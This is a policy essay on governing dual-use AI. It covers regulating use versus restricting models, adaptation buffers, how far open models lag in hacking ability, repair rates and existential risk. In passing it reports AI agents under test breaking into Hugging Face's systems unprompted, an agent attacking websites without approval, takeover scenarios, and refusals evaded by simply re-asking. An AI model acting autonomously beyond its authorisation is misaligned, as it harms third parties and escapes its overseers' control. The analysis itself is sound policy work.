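In a later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok offers an economic reason for stability. He compares fears about new weapons with predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil became scarce. The forecasters extended the trend in oil prices but ignored the substitutes people would find when prices rose. Similarly, when accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a US president, the Secret Service responded by buying an armoured car and bulletproof glass.

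If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any protection that costs less than the carrier. Tabarrok concludes that the more an attack threatens, the more defenders can afford to spend on stopping it, so changes in the balance between attack and defense partly correct themselves.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which attackers improve and defenders do nothing. But the defenders' spending is a cost of the new weapon, even when nobody dies. The argument also works better for presidents and aircraft carriers than for small targets. A clinic with $200,000 at stake won't buy protection that costs $500,000. Some threats have no defence that anyone can buy in time, however much is at stake.

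A tool that helps equally with writing attacks and writing patches can also leave site owners exposed if they don't install patches any faster. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published patch into an attack, and owners take 20 days to install it, so they are safe. If a tool makes technical work ten times as fast, the attackers finish in three days, but owners who install patches by hand, between other jobs, may still take 20. They would then be exposed for 17 days.

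### How governing use works

Governing use requires a law against the harmful act, someone to notice it, investigators who can trace it to a person, and a court that can punish them. Owners of potential targets can also make them harder to attack, which helps even if the police never catch anyone.

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, says governments have usually regulated how people use a technology rather than how it is developed. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but it doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. People could build with the internet's basic protocols for websites and email without meeting regulatory obligations, but they were liable if they used them to break the law. Fraud is also illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so Perault would rather have governments train prosecutors and help agencies share information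 than write rules for developers.

He adds that rules on developers favour large companies. A rule that costs $2 million a year to comply with would take up 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million, but 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $2 billion. A government could reduce this effect by applying the rule only to the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train.

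Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and could profit from lighter rules on developers, so readers should check his claims against other evidence. His history, for example, is selective. Governments do regulate how companies design cars and make medicines, because too many people would die if they waited to punish careless manufacturers. The hammer comparison works only for tools that can hurt one person at a time.

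Laws can target specific uses of a tool. Nearly all US states now prohibit fake intimate images of people who did not consent to them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). A federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, targets people who share such images and requires platforms to remove them after a complaint. People can still use image generators for anything else. But laws about use can also be too broad. Federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws might have deterred parody and satire. Curl and Rozenshtein take no side, but they warn that restricting offensive capabilities may damage useful ones, while spreading AI among many developers may make enforcement harder.

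Punishment deters a rational thief if the expected penalty exceeds the expected profit. Suppose breaking into a computer costs a thief $60,000 in time and equipment and brings in $100,000, for a profit of $40,000. If going to prison is as bad for the thief as losing $1 million, the police need to catch more than 4% of such thieves to make the crime unprofitable. A tool that cuts the thief's costs to $10,000 raises the profit to $90,000, so the police now need to catch more than 9%. Deterrence could survive if investigators used the tool to more than double their success rate. If the tool helped thieves and computer owners equally but didn't help investigators, deterrence would weaken.

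### Where punishment and monitoring fail

No punishment deters someone who is willing to die. Suing attackers also has limits, since a person with $50,000 who causes $50 million of damage can repay only 0.1% of it. Against attacks that kill thousands of people, governing use would have to rely on preventive policing, with the intrusive surveillance that Bostrom describes.

Open-weight models cause a different problem, because developers can't monitor them on other people's computers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that unless governments intervene, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that the most advanced models pose now. He describes a conflict between security officials who find this intolerable and people who find the likely restrictions almost as bad. Someone who prefers governing use to restricting models may therefore have to choose between accepting some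 undetected misuse and letting the state inspect private computers.

Governing use also assumes there is a user to hold responsible. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a report the following month by METR, which evaluates AI systems. No customer had asked for the attack. Danaher anticipated this difficulty when he wrote that the idea that technology is neutral would lose its appeal once machines pursued their own aims. The law could hold the developer responsible, but that would regulate how companies build and test models.

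Authorities also can't respond to an incident until they know about it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* uses the Hugging Face case to show that the European Union's reporting requirement for serious incidents has important limits, and warns that similar incidents could go unreported.

### Concentrated power

Some people oppose restricting AI models because they fear those who would still have full access. Howard (2023) made the best-known version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

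Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a pen that can't be used to write a blackmail note. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model secret and let the public use a limited service. But people inside the company can study the full model, alter it and use it to build better ones, so they would become extremely powerful if AI did. Howard expected that others would then train their own models, which he thought might cost about $100 million, or get hold of existing ones through bribery, blackmail or theft, so only law-abiding members of the public would be restricted to the limited service. Ambitious people would also seek jobs in the companies and agencies that controlled access, and a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

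He preferred regulating risky applications, such as those in medicine, and making companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. If a machine that prints DNA could produce a dangerous virus, he wrote, securing all such machines would be a big job, but a much smaller one than controlling all the world's computers.

Howard's claim that models are trivially easy to copy is in tension with his claim that restrictions would concentrate power in a few hands. If copies leak easily, the public will soon have them too, and the concentration won't last. Power may stay concentrated if companies can prevent leaks, but then fewer criminals will have the model. He is probably right that a partly effective restriction would put honest people at a disadvantage, because criminals who get the model would ignore the restriction. How serious this is depends on how far the public's tools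 lag behind the restricted ones.

Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is true of a model stored on a disk, but developers run their models throughout testing, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Even if testing counts as a use, a law that covered only customers would not apply to it.

The fear of concentrated power is still a reason to choose restrictions carefully. Requiring a developer to publish test results adds less to anyone's power than letting an official decide who may build a model. Liability is also less likely than licensing to create a single gatekeeper, although large companies can afford it more easily than small ones.

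### Resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the fullest recent case for leaving tools available in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in May 2026. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from releasing some products.

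Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it:

- restricts activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen,
- limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm,
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Supporters of neutrality argue that a company that makes a dual-use tool is not committing the crimes others commit with it, and that stopping the tool's release also deprives honest users of it.

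Proponents of neutrality think attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would take great effort and achieve little. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it works as well as it does because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. A government determined to enforce restrictions would have to control open-weight models, then access to models through company servers, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish or where they may travel. It would face similar demands with each new dual-use technology.

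The US Constitution might prevent some forms of suppression. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, find that it places significant constraints on licensing AI models and classifying AI research, even though they think AI may pose catastrophic risks.

A bill from 1995 shows how legislators can move from restricting information to governing its use. After the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed banning all bomb-making instructions from the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have not always shown such restraint. Terrorist attacks with dynamite, for example, helped expand FBI surveillance.

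Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative to restricting access is resilience, meaning a system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars of damage, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and installed fixes more reliably. Automated programs have for years been better than people at finding many kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to get around these controls.

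The older flaw-finding programs are an imperfect precedent because turning the flaws they found into attacks usually took an expert. AI models have already helped a novice, Otto, find a critical flaw. A model that supplies expertise as well as speed could add far more attackers than the older tools did.

Screening DNA orders also has two of the three features that Kapoor and Narayanan object to. It is a precaution against attacks that have not happened, and it burdens suppliers and honest customers. They treat the three features as matters of degree, so they could answer that a paperwork check on one dangerous step is a much smaller burden than a licence for a general-purpose model. That answer is reasonable, but it means that they and supporters of restriction disagree partly about where to put the check.

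Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier because the president can do it alone. This weakens their case, because the realistic alternative to a restriction may be a resilience programme that never gets enough money. They reply that a country which relies on restriction alone will suffer more when someone finds a cheaper way to train dangerous models.

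### Which harms this approach can handle

Governing use works best against harms that happen often, that people can see and that victims can recover from. When harms are frequent, the police get practice and governments can find out whether a policy works. If there are 1,000 frauds a year and a new law cuts them to 800, officials will probably notice within a year or two. If a policy cuts the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1% to 0.5%, they will have almost no way of knowing. Even fifty years without an epidemic would be weak evidence that the policy had worked, because the chance of that is about 61% at the higher risk and 78% at the lower one.

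| Harm | Frequent? | Visible? | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | Yes | Usually, once victims check their accounts | Mostly |
| Ransomware at a hospital with backups | Yes | Almost at once | Files yes, but delayed treatment may cost lives |
| Theft of government secrets | Yes | Often not | Rarely |
| An engineered epidemic | No | Only after people fall ill | No |

The approach is well suited to fraud, and to most ransomware if victims have good backups. It is poorly suited to espionage, even though espionage is common, because a spy may leave no trace and a stolen secret can't be made secret again. It is least suited to epidemics, because a single failure could do so much harm that we can't rely on learning from it.

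Governments that prefer to wait for evidence of harm need to prepare while they wait. *Radical Optionality* argues that it will take years to build institutions able to govern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Training investigators, replacing old hospital software and stockpiling vaccines also take years.

Governing use can also prevent some catastrophic harms by making targets harder to attack, which doesn't depend on catching or deterring anyone. Screening DNA orders, for example, can stop even an attacker who is willing to die. But the protection has to be in place before the attack and cover every supplier the attacker could use.

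## How long a restriction lasts and what the time buys

Holding back a dangerous tool can give defenders time to prepare, but only until other people can build or download something equivalent. The value of that time depends on how fast defenders work, which varies widely between organisations.

### Why permanent denial gets harder

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the case for restricting AI that could help terrorists. But she rejects the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors that governments keep such AI out of reach indefinitely.

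Her argument starts from the observation that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching what the best model could do a few years ago keeps getting cheaper because researchers find more efficient methods and chips improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

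If a dangerous capability cost $100 million at first and its price fell tenfold every two years, it would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. Inspectors could start by watching a handful of large companies, but six years later they would have to watch every small firm and some private individuals.

Toner separates two things a government might try to control. A frontier target is the most advanced systems at any given time. Only a few organisations can build these systems, on sites that may hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so export controls on chips can reduce the number of organisations able to do it. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Terrorists need only a model with that ability, even an old one, and export controls won't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

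Toner illustrates the difference with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but she thinks AI is, since something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that this delay is a year or less.

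This is a strong argument against trying to keep a piece of software from people forever. It is weaker where an attacker also needs something governments can still control, such as synthetic DNA.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner thinks many supporters of open models end their argument too early. They show that permanent denial would be oppressive and ineffective, but the danger remains. She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability is first seen and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

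Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many strains of flu. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Many of the measures do not use AI.

Some people have suggested to Toner that defenders will be safe as long as they have a newer model than the attackers, for example by using GPT-6 against attacks written with help from GPT-5. She expects this to work to some extent in some cases, but even the best fix protects only the people who install it.

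Developers can lengthen the buffer by making it end later, which means keeping new models private and releasing open equivalents after a lag. They can also make it start earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps novices. A forecast six months ahead gives defenders as much extra time as a six-month delay in release, and nobody has to go without the tool. But people are less likely to act on a forecast than on a capability they have already seen.

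Toner does not claim that this approach will be enough. She doesn't like humanity's chances if AI advances very fast, because several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, political turmoil and possibly a loss of control over the AI systems themselves. If each buffer lasts ten months, defenders can deal with new dangerous capabilities one at a time when they appear once a year, but have to deal with five at once when they appear every two months. The buffer could also turn out shorter than expected if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

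She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that people could adapt to an AI takeover, because societies have long experience with technologies that give criminals more power but none with machines more capable than people.

Supporters and critics of nonproliferation may disagree less than they seem to. When Toner presses people who favour nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. She would support that too, but she objects to presenting a temporary delay as a permanent ban, which makes the delay sound invasive and unworkable.

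### How far open models lag behind

The gap between the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and the best open-weight models is a rough measure of how much time a restriction buys. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year. On its index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated a gap of about three months.

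For hacking, the gap seems to be somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways:

- **Short tasks.** AISI gave the models 70 problems, from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that take an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
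- **A long attack.** The models had to break through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model for hacking even then.

V4-Pro's lag on the long attack was therefore more than seven months. AISI gives this test less weight because the institute has only a few such simulations, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than poor hacking. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, so the results don't show how any of these models would do against a well-guarded company.

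Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, found that open models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months in offensive hacking. Lyptus also found that the length of the tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI did not give the lag in months.

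These averages may not hold for a sudden jump in capability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict how soon open models will match them. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, so a lag of six to seven months puts it at about the level of leading models in January or February, before either jump.

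A weaker model can still be more useful to an attacker if it is cheap and nobody monitors how it is used. A long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

How long a restriction delays access also depends on a small number of companies. An American developer that holds back its own model cannot stop DeepSeek from publishing one. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company planned to use that time to test and strengthen its safeguards.

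### How much defenders repair in time

To see what a delay can achieve, suppose a new closed model reveals a flaw in many systems, and their owners start repairing them at once. Attackers get an equally capable open model four months later, or ten months later if a restriction adds six. If owners repair half of the remaining systems every h months, the share still exposed after t months is 2^(−t/h).

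| Time owners take to repair half | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 31% |
| 24 months | 89% | 75% |

The extra six months halve the number of exposed systems if owners act quickly, but reduce it by only about a sixth if they act slowly. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would reduce the exposed share from 63% to 59% with fast owners and from 89% to 88% with slow ones.

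Real repairs progress less smoothly than this curve. The telecommunications company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with security flaws that the US government lists because attackers are already using them. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

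If every unrepaired system had an even chance of repair in each 43-day period, fewer than 1% would remain exposed after ten months. But 74% of the flaws were not fully fixed, so the 43-day median presumably covers only those that organisations did fix. If 26% of systems are repaired at that pace and the rest never are, 78% are still exposed after four months and 74% after ten. In that case, restricting the capability for those six extra months protects almost nobody, because most of the owners who were going to repair their systems have already done so.

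In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start by letting them use Mythos Preview before anyone else. By 22 May 2026, about a month after the project began, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

Some partners kept up with repairs. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Volunteer projects had a harder time. Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 repairs on Anthropic's public list of findings, or 0.8% of the total, and fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer. That count evidently leaves out much of what partners fix in their own software,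 since Mozilla alone fixed more than 202 flaws. Still, the figures suggest that for many open-source projects, most of the time the restriction bought had passed before anyone told the maintainers about the flaws.

### Organisations that adapt slowly

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that rely on old software and install updates late. Such companies are common. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

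Two attacks in 2017 show how such companies fail to use the time they have. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the WannaCry program spread through hundreds of thousands of computers, locking their files and causing more than $4 billion in losses. The credit agency Equifax learned in March of a serious flaw in software it used, and its staff fixed it within days, except on one old application they missed. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until the end of July.

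Equifax also had a much longer warning. Auditors had told it years earlier to automate its updates and keep a complete list of its machines, and either step might have caught the forgotten application. A direct competitor had suffered a similarly large attack. Equifax had spent two years trying to modernise its security and had not finished, so more time would have helped only if the company had worked faster.

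Many companies neglect security because doing so seems profitable. Until recently there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, so most escaped notice. Companies also don't bear the full cost when customers' passwords and card details leak. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI makes neglect less profitable by making attacks cheaper and giving more people the skill to launch them.

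AI also shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw once its fix is public. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them on its own. It also built eight attacks from 21 Windows fixes whose source code is not public. Each of those attacks gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could do something similar for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that were visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a while.

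AI can help defenders too, but the help reaches slow organisations late. Software makers were already fairly quick to write fixes. Google's security researchers found that makers fixed about 97% of the previously unknown flaws the researchers reported within the agreed deadline, usually 90 days. The delay comes afterwards, when each company has to test the fix on its own mix of old and new systems. An AI program that tracks a company's machines could have spotted Equifax's forgotten application, but someone has to pay for it, connect it and act on its warnings.

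Slow companies do benefit when a large supplier installs repairs to its software for them, but even that can take time. In 2014, the developers of a widely used encryption library had a simple fix for a flaw called Heartbleed, but customers whose network equipment contained the library had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to pass on the fix. Some never got it because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

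Many companies wait for an attack before they spend more on security. If attacks hit many of them at once, they will all try to hire from the same small pool of specialists. The extra time a restriction provides is therefore most valuable to a company that starts hiring before it has been attacked, which is when its managers find the expense hardest to justify.

### When the restriction slows defenders too

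Restrictions can also hinder defenders. A developer may refuse honest questions about software flaws, or a delay may keep defenders from using an open model that would have helped them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

In the illustration above, owners repair half of their remaining exposed systems every six months, so 63% are still exposed when attackers get the model after four months. Suppose a restriction makes attackers wait ten months but also slows repairs. If owners now take 15 months to repair half, the exposed share is again 63%, because 10/15 equals 4/6. If they take longer than that, the restriction leaves more systems exposed when attackers get the model. In general, a restriction backfires when it lengthens repairs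 by a larger factor than it lengthens the attackers' wait.

In this example, six extra months lengthen the wait from four months to ten, so the restriction would backfire only if it made repairs take more than 2.5 times as long. A two-week delay lengthens the wait by only an eighth, so it would backfire if repairs took more than an eighth longer. Very short delays are therefore worthwhile only if they barely slow defenders, for example because vetted defenders already have the model.

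People disagree about how much defenders need open models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, calls this overstated and thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

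Both may be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can use an open model during a break-in, so it would lose something under a restriction. A hospital that takes years to replace its software would hardly use the open model, so it would lose little. But because it is so slow, it would also gain little from an extra six months unless someone helped it use the time.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

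Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to list what people can do with a buffer. They divide the path to harm into five stages and ask what could interrupt each one. The table follows their example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

| Stage | What happens | What could prevent it or limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a capable model | Not building the capability, or training the model to refuse |
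| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Gradual release; closing abusive accounts |
| Use | The criminal writes to the staff | *Avoidance*: making staff contact details harder to find; a credible threat of punishment |
| Initial harm | An employee lets the criminal into the company's systems | *Defence*: training staff; limiting who can open sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign government buys the stolen weapon designs | *Remedy*: storing false documents among the real ones |

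Measures at the first two stages change the capability or its spread. Avoidance, defence and remedy are forms of adaptation, which means reducing the damage while taking the spread as given. Bernardi and his co-authors compare the two approaches to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

They expect restrictions to become less effective, for much the same reason Toner does, and add that restrictions can fail early. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. Better adaptation would also make it safer to let a model keep the knowledge of viruses that students and scientists need.

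The framework helps identify options, but Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how well any particular measure would work. The framework also omits how long each measure takes, which matters when the buffer is only a few months. The arms manufacturer could restrict access to its files within weeks. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest adding spare capacity so that a service can continue after part of it fails. Doing this for a power grid could take much longer than any current lag between closed and open models.

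### Short and long timelines

The value of a delay also depends on when very powerful AI arrives. Such AI might make today's attacks easy to stop, or it might bring dangers that overshadow them. Either way, today's tool would be a major worry only from the day attackers get it until that AI arrives. If very powerful AI is two years away and attackers would get the tool in four months without a restriction, that period lasts 20 months, and a restriction that delays them by six months removes 30% of it. If very powerful AI is 20 years away, the same delay removes less than 3%.

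This assumes that owners repair nothing in the meantime. The next table includes the earlier repair rates. It sums the number of exposed systems over every month that attackers have the tool, and shows how much of that total a six-month restriction removes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Time owners take to repair half | Very powerful AI in 2 years | Very powerful AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
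| 6 months | 56% | 50% |
| 24 months | 36% | 16% |
| They never repair anything | 30% | 3% |

When owners repair quickly, most of the danger comes in the first months, so a brief restriction removes about half of it regardless of when very powerful AI arrives. The arrival date matters most when owners repair slowly. In that case, a six-month restriction does little about a danger that lasts for decades.

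The case for an open-ended restriction depends much more on when very powerful AI will arrive, because the losses add up each year. If a tool would bring $60 million a year in benefits outside security, withholding it until then costs $120 million over two years and $1.2 billion over twenty. If the chance of a leak is 10% a year, the restriction has an 81% chance of holding for two years but only a 12% chance of holding for twenty. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon can therefore support a strict restriction while giving up fairly little, but someone who expects it much later has to accept losing many more years of benefits, and the tool will probably leak anyway.

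Short timelines also leave less time to build defences and benefit from them. A programme that takes three years to replace old software in hospitals is no use if very powerful AI arrives in two years, but could protect patients for 17 years if the AI arrives in 20. With only two years, it makes more sense to concentrate on measures that work within months, such as automatic updates and screening of DNA orders.

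Fast progress has one advantage for defenders who can use closed models. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every six months, a six-month lag leaves attackers with open models that handle tasks half as long as the defenders' models can. If it doubles every three months, the same lag leaves them with a quarter. The wider gap helps a company like Mozilla, which can turn a better model into repairs almost at once. It does much less for an organisation that still has to find the staff to install the repairs.

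Forecasts differ enough to support opposite policies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI systems carry out widespread attacks on their own by February 2027. A restriction lasting a few months would cover much of the time left before that date. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for resilience over restriction, expect AI to change the labour market slowly, which suggests many years in which restricted capabilities could leak and defences could improve. The program exploit_agent has already attacked websites without a person's approval, but it was one program on one server, a much smaller scale than AI 2027 describes.

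The case for a restriction with an end date depends less on which side is right, since a six-month delay gives up the same six months of benefits on either view. Whether to renew it depends on how much owners have repaired. If they repaired half of their systems in the first six months, another six might protect half of the rest. If they repaired almost nothing, an extension on the same terms would probably achieve as little as the original delay, and money to help them install repairs would do more.

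## How default existential risk changes the answer

Restricting a dual-use tool gives people time to prepare, but they remain exposed to other threats in the meantime. This could matter a great deal if humanity is already in serious danger. Default existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of human prospects, if nobody builds or spreads the tool. Someone who thinks this chance is high may reason that the tool can't make things much worse and might help. Whether they are right depends on the source of the risk as well as its size.

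### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. The longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Likewise, the longer the world goes without a way to prevent great-power wars, the more likely a nuclear war becomes.

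Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from going through a change and ends when the change does. It usually has no simple relation to how long the change takes, since running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. The arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be a transition risk if it happened quickly. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps very little on whether the change took milliseconds or hours.

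Bostrom imagined a lever that makes technology and institutions change faster while daily life goes on at its usual pace. People worried about state risk should speed things up if they have a realistic prospect of reaching a safer era. If they knew a coming transition would destroy humanity, they should slow things down so that more generations could live first, though Bostrom considered such certainty too pessimistic. He thought state risk was fairly low, so a ten-year delay would add little danger, and the extra time to prepare might make later transitions much safer.

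He also considers something that speeds up everything. The same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, so the outcome would not change. No real tool speeds up everything. An AI model that doubled the pace of all research, for example, would not make asteroids arrive sooner, but it also wouldn't make voters or diplomats learn faster.

### Making everyone think better

Enhancing human intelligence, for example through genetic selection, is a nearly pure example of a technology that helps good and bad actors alike. It would probably bring dangerous inventions sooner, but it would also make people better at dealing with them. Bostrom thinks its value depends on what kind of problem people have to solve.

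Suppose someone is going to invent a weapon that gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity would have about a 59% chance of surviving five such wars. To be safe, countries would have to learn to avoid war altogether, and that might take generations of experience, however clever people were. In that case, cognitive enhancement would only bring the weapon sooner.

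Controlling a superintelligence is a different kind of problem because it takes foresight and theory, since nobody can practise on the real event. If cognitive enhancement sped up AI development and control research equally, people would do the same research in fewer years. Bostrom expects a net benefit, because control research may depend more on exceptional ability, and cleverer people are more likely to see why it matters. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable as far as this danger is concerned.

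He reaches the opposite conclusion, also tentatively, about faster computer hardware. Like enhancement, it helps almost everyone, but it leaves less time for research on control and makes it easier to build AI by brute force, which may produce systems that are harder to control. He adds that faster hardware could still be worthwhile if other existential risks were extremely large.

### When a tool shortens the danger

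A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a finding, shows how large they would need to be. Suppose humanity faces a background risk of b a year for Y years and is safe afterwards. A tool makes progress s times as fast, so the dangerous period lasts Y/s years, but people might misuse the tool to cause an existential catastrophe, which adds a risk of m a year. The yearly risks add up to bY without the tool and (b + m)Y/s with it. The tool lowers the total when:

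m < b(s − 1)

If the dangerous period lasts 50 years, the tool halves it and the misuse risk is 0.5% a year, the results are as follows.

| Background risk a year | Total risk without the tool | Total risk with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% |

The same tool is a good bet in the first row but a bad one in the second. The length of the period changes the size of the tool's effect, but not whether it helps or hurts.

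For their economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use an existential risk of about 0.1% a year today, following the economist Nicholas Stern. They also cite an estimate that natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes contribute less than one in 870,000 a year. A tool that doubled the pace of progress would therefore have to carry almost no existential misuse risk to be worth having as protection against natural dangers, so the case for faster progress rests almost entirely on dangers that people have created.

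The illustration also assumes an unusually large benefit, since few tools could halve a 50-year period. A tool that shortened it by a single year would lower the total risk only if m were less than b/49, which is about 0.02% a year when b is 1%. The formula also assumes that misuse stops being a threat when the dangerous period ends. If the period fell to 25 years but the misuse risk continued for the full 50, the risks in the first row would add up to the same amount with or without the tool. The case for hurrying also depends on a safer era following the dangerous period.

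However, m includes only misuse that could end humanity's prospects. For a program that finds flaws in website software, m may be close to zero, so even a slight speed-up would lower existential risk. Break-ins using the program would still do harm, but they wouldn't threaten humanity's future. A technique that makes viruses deadlier could have a much larger m.

### When the danger comes from the technology itself

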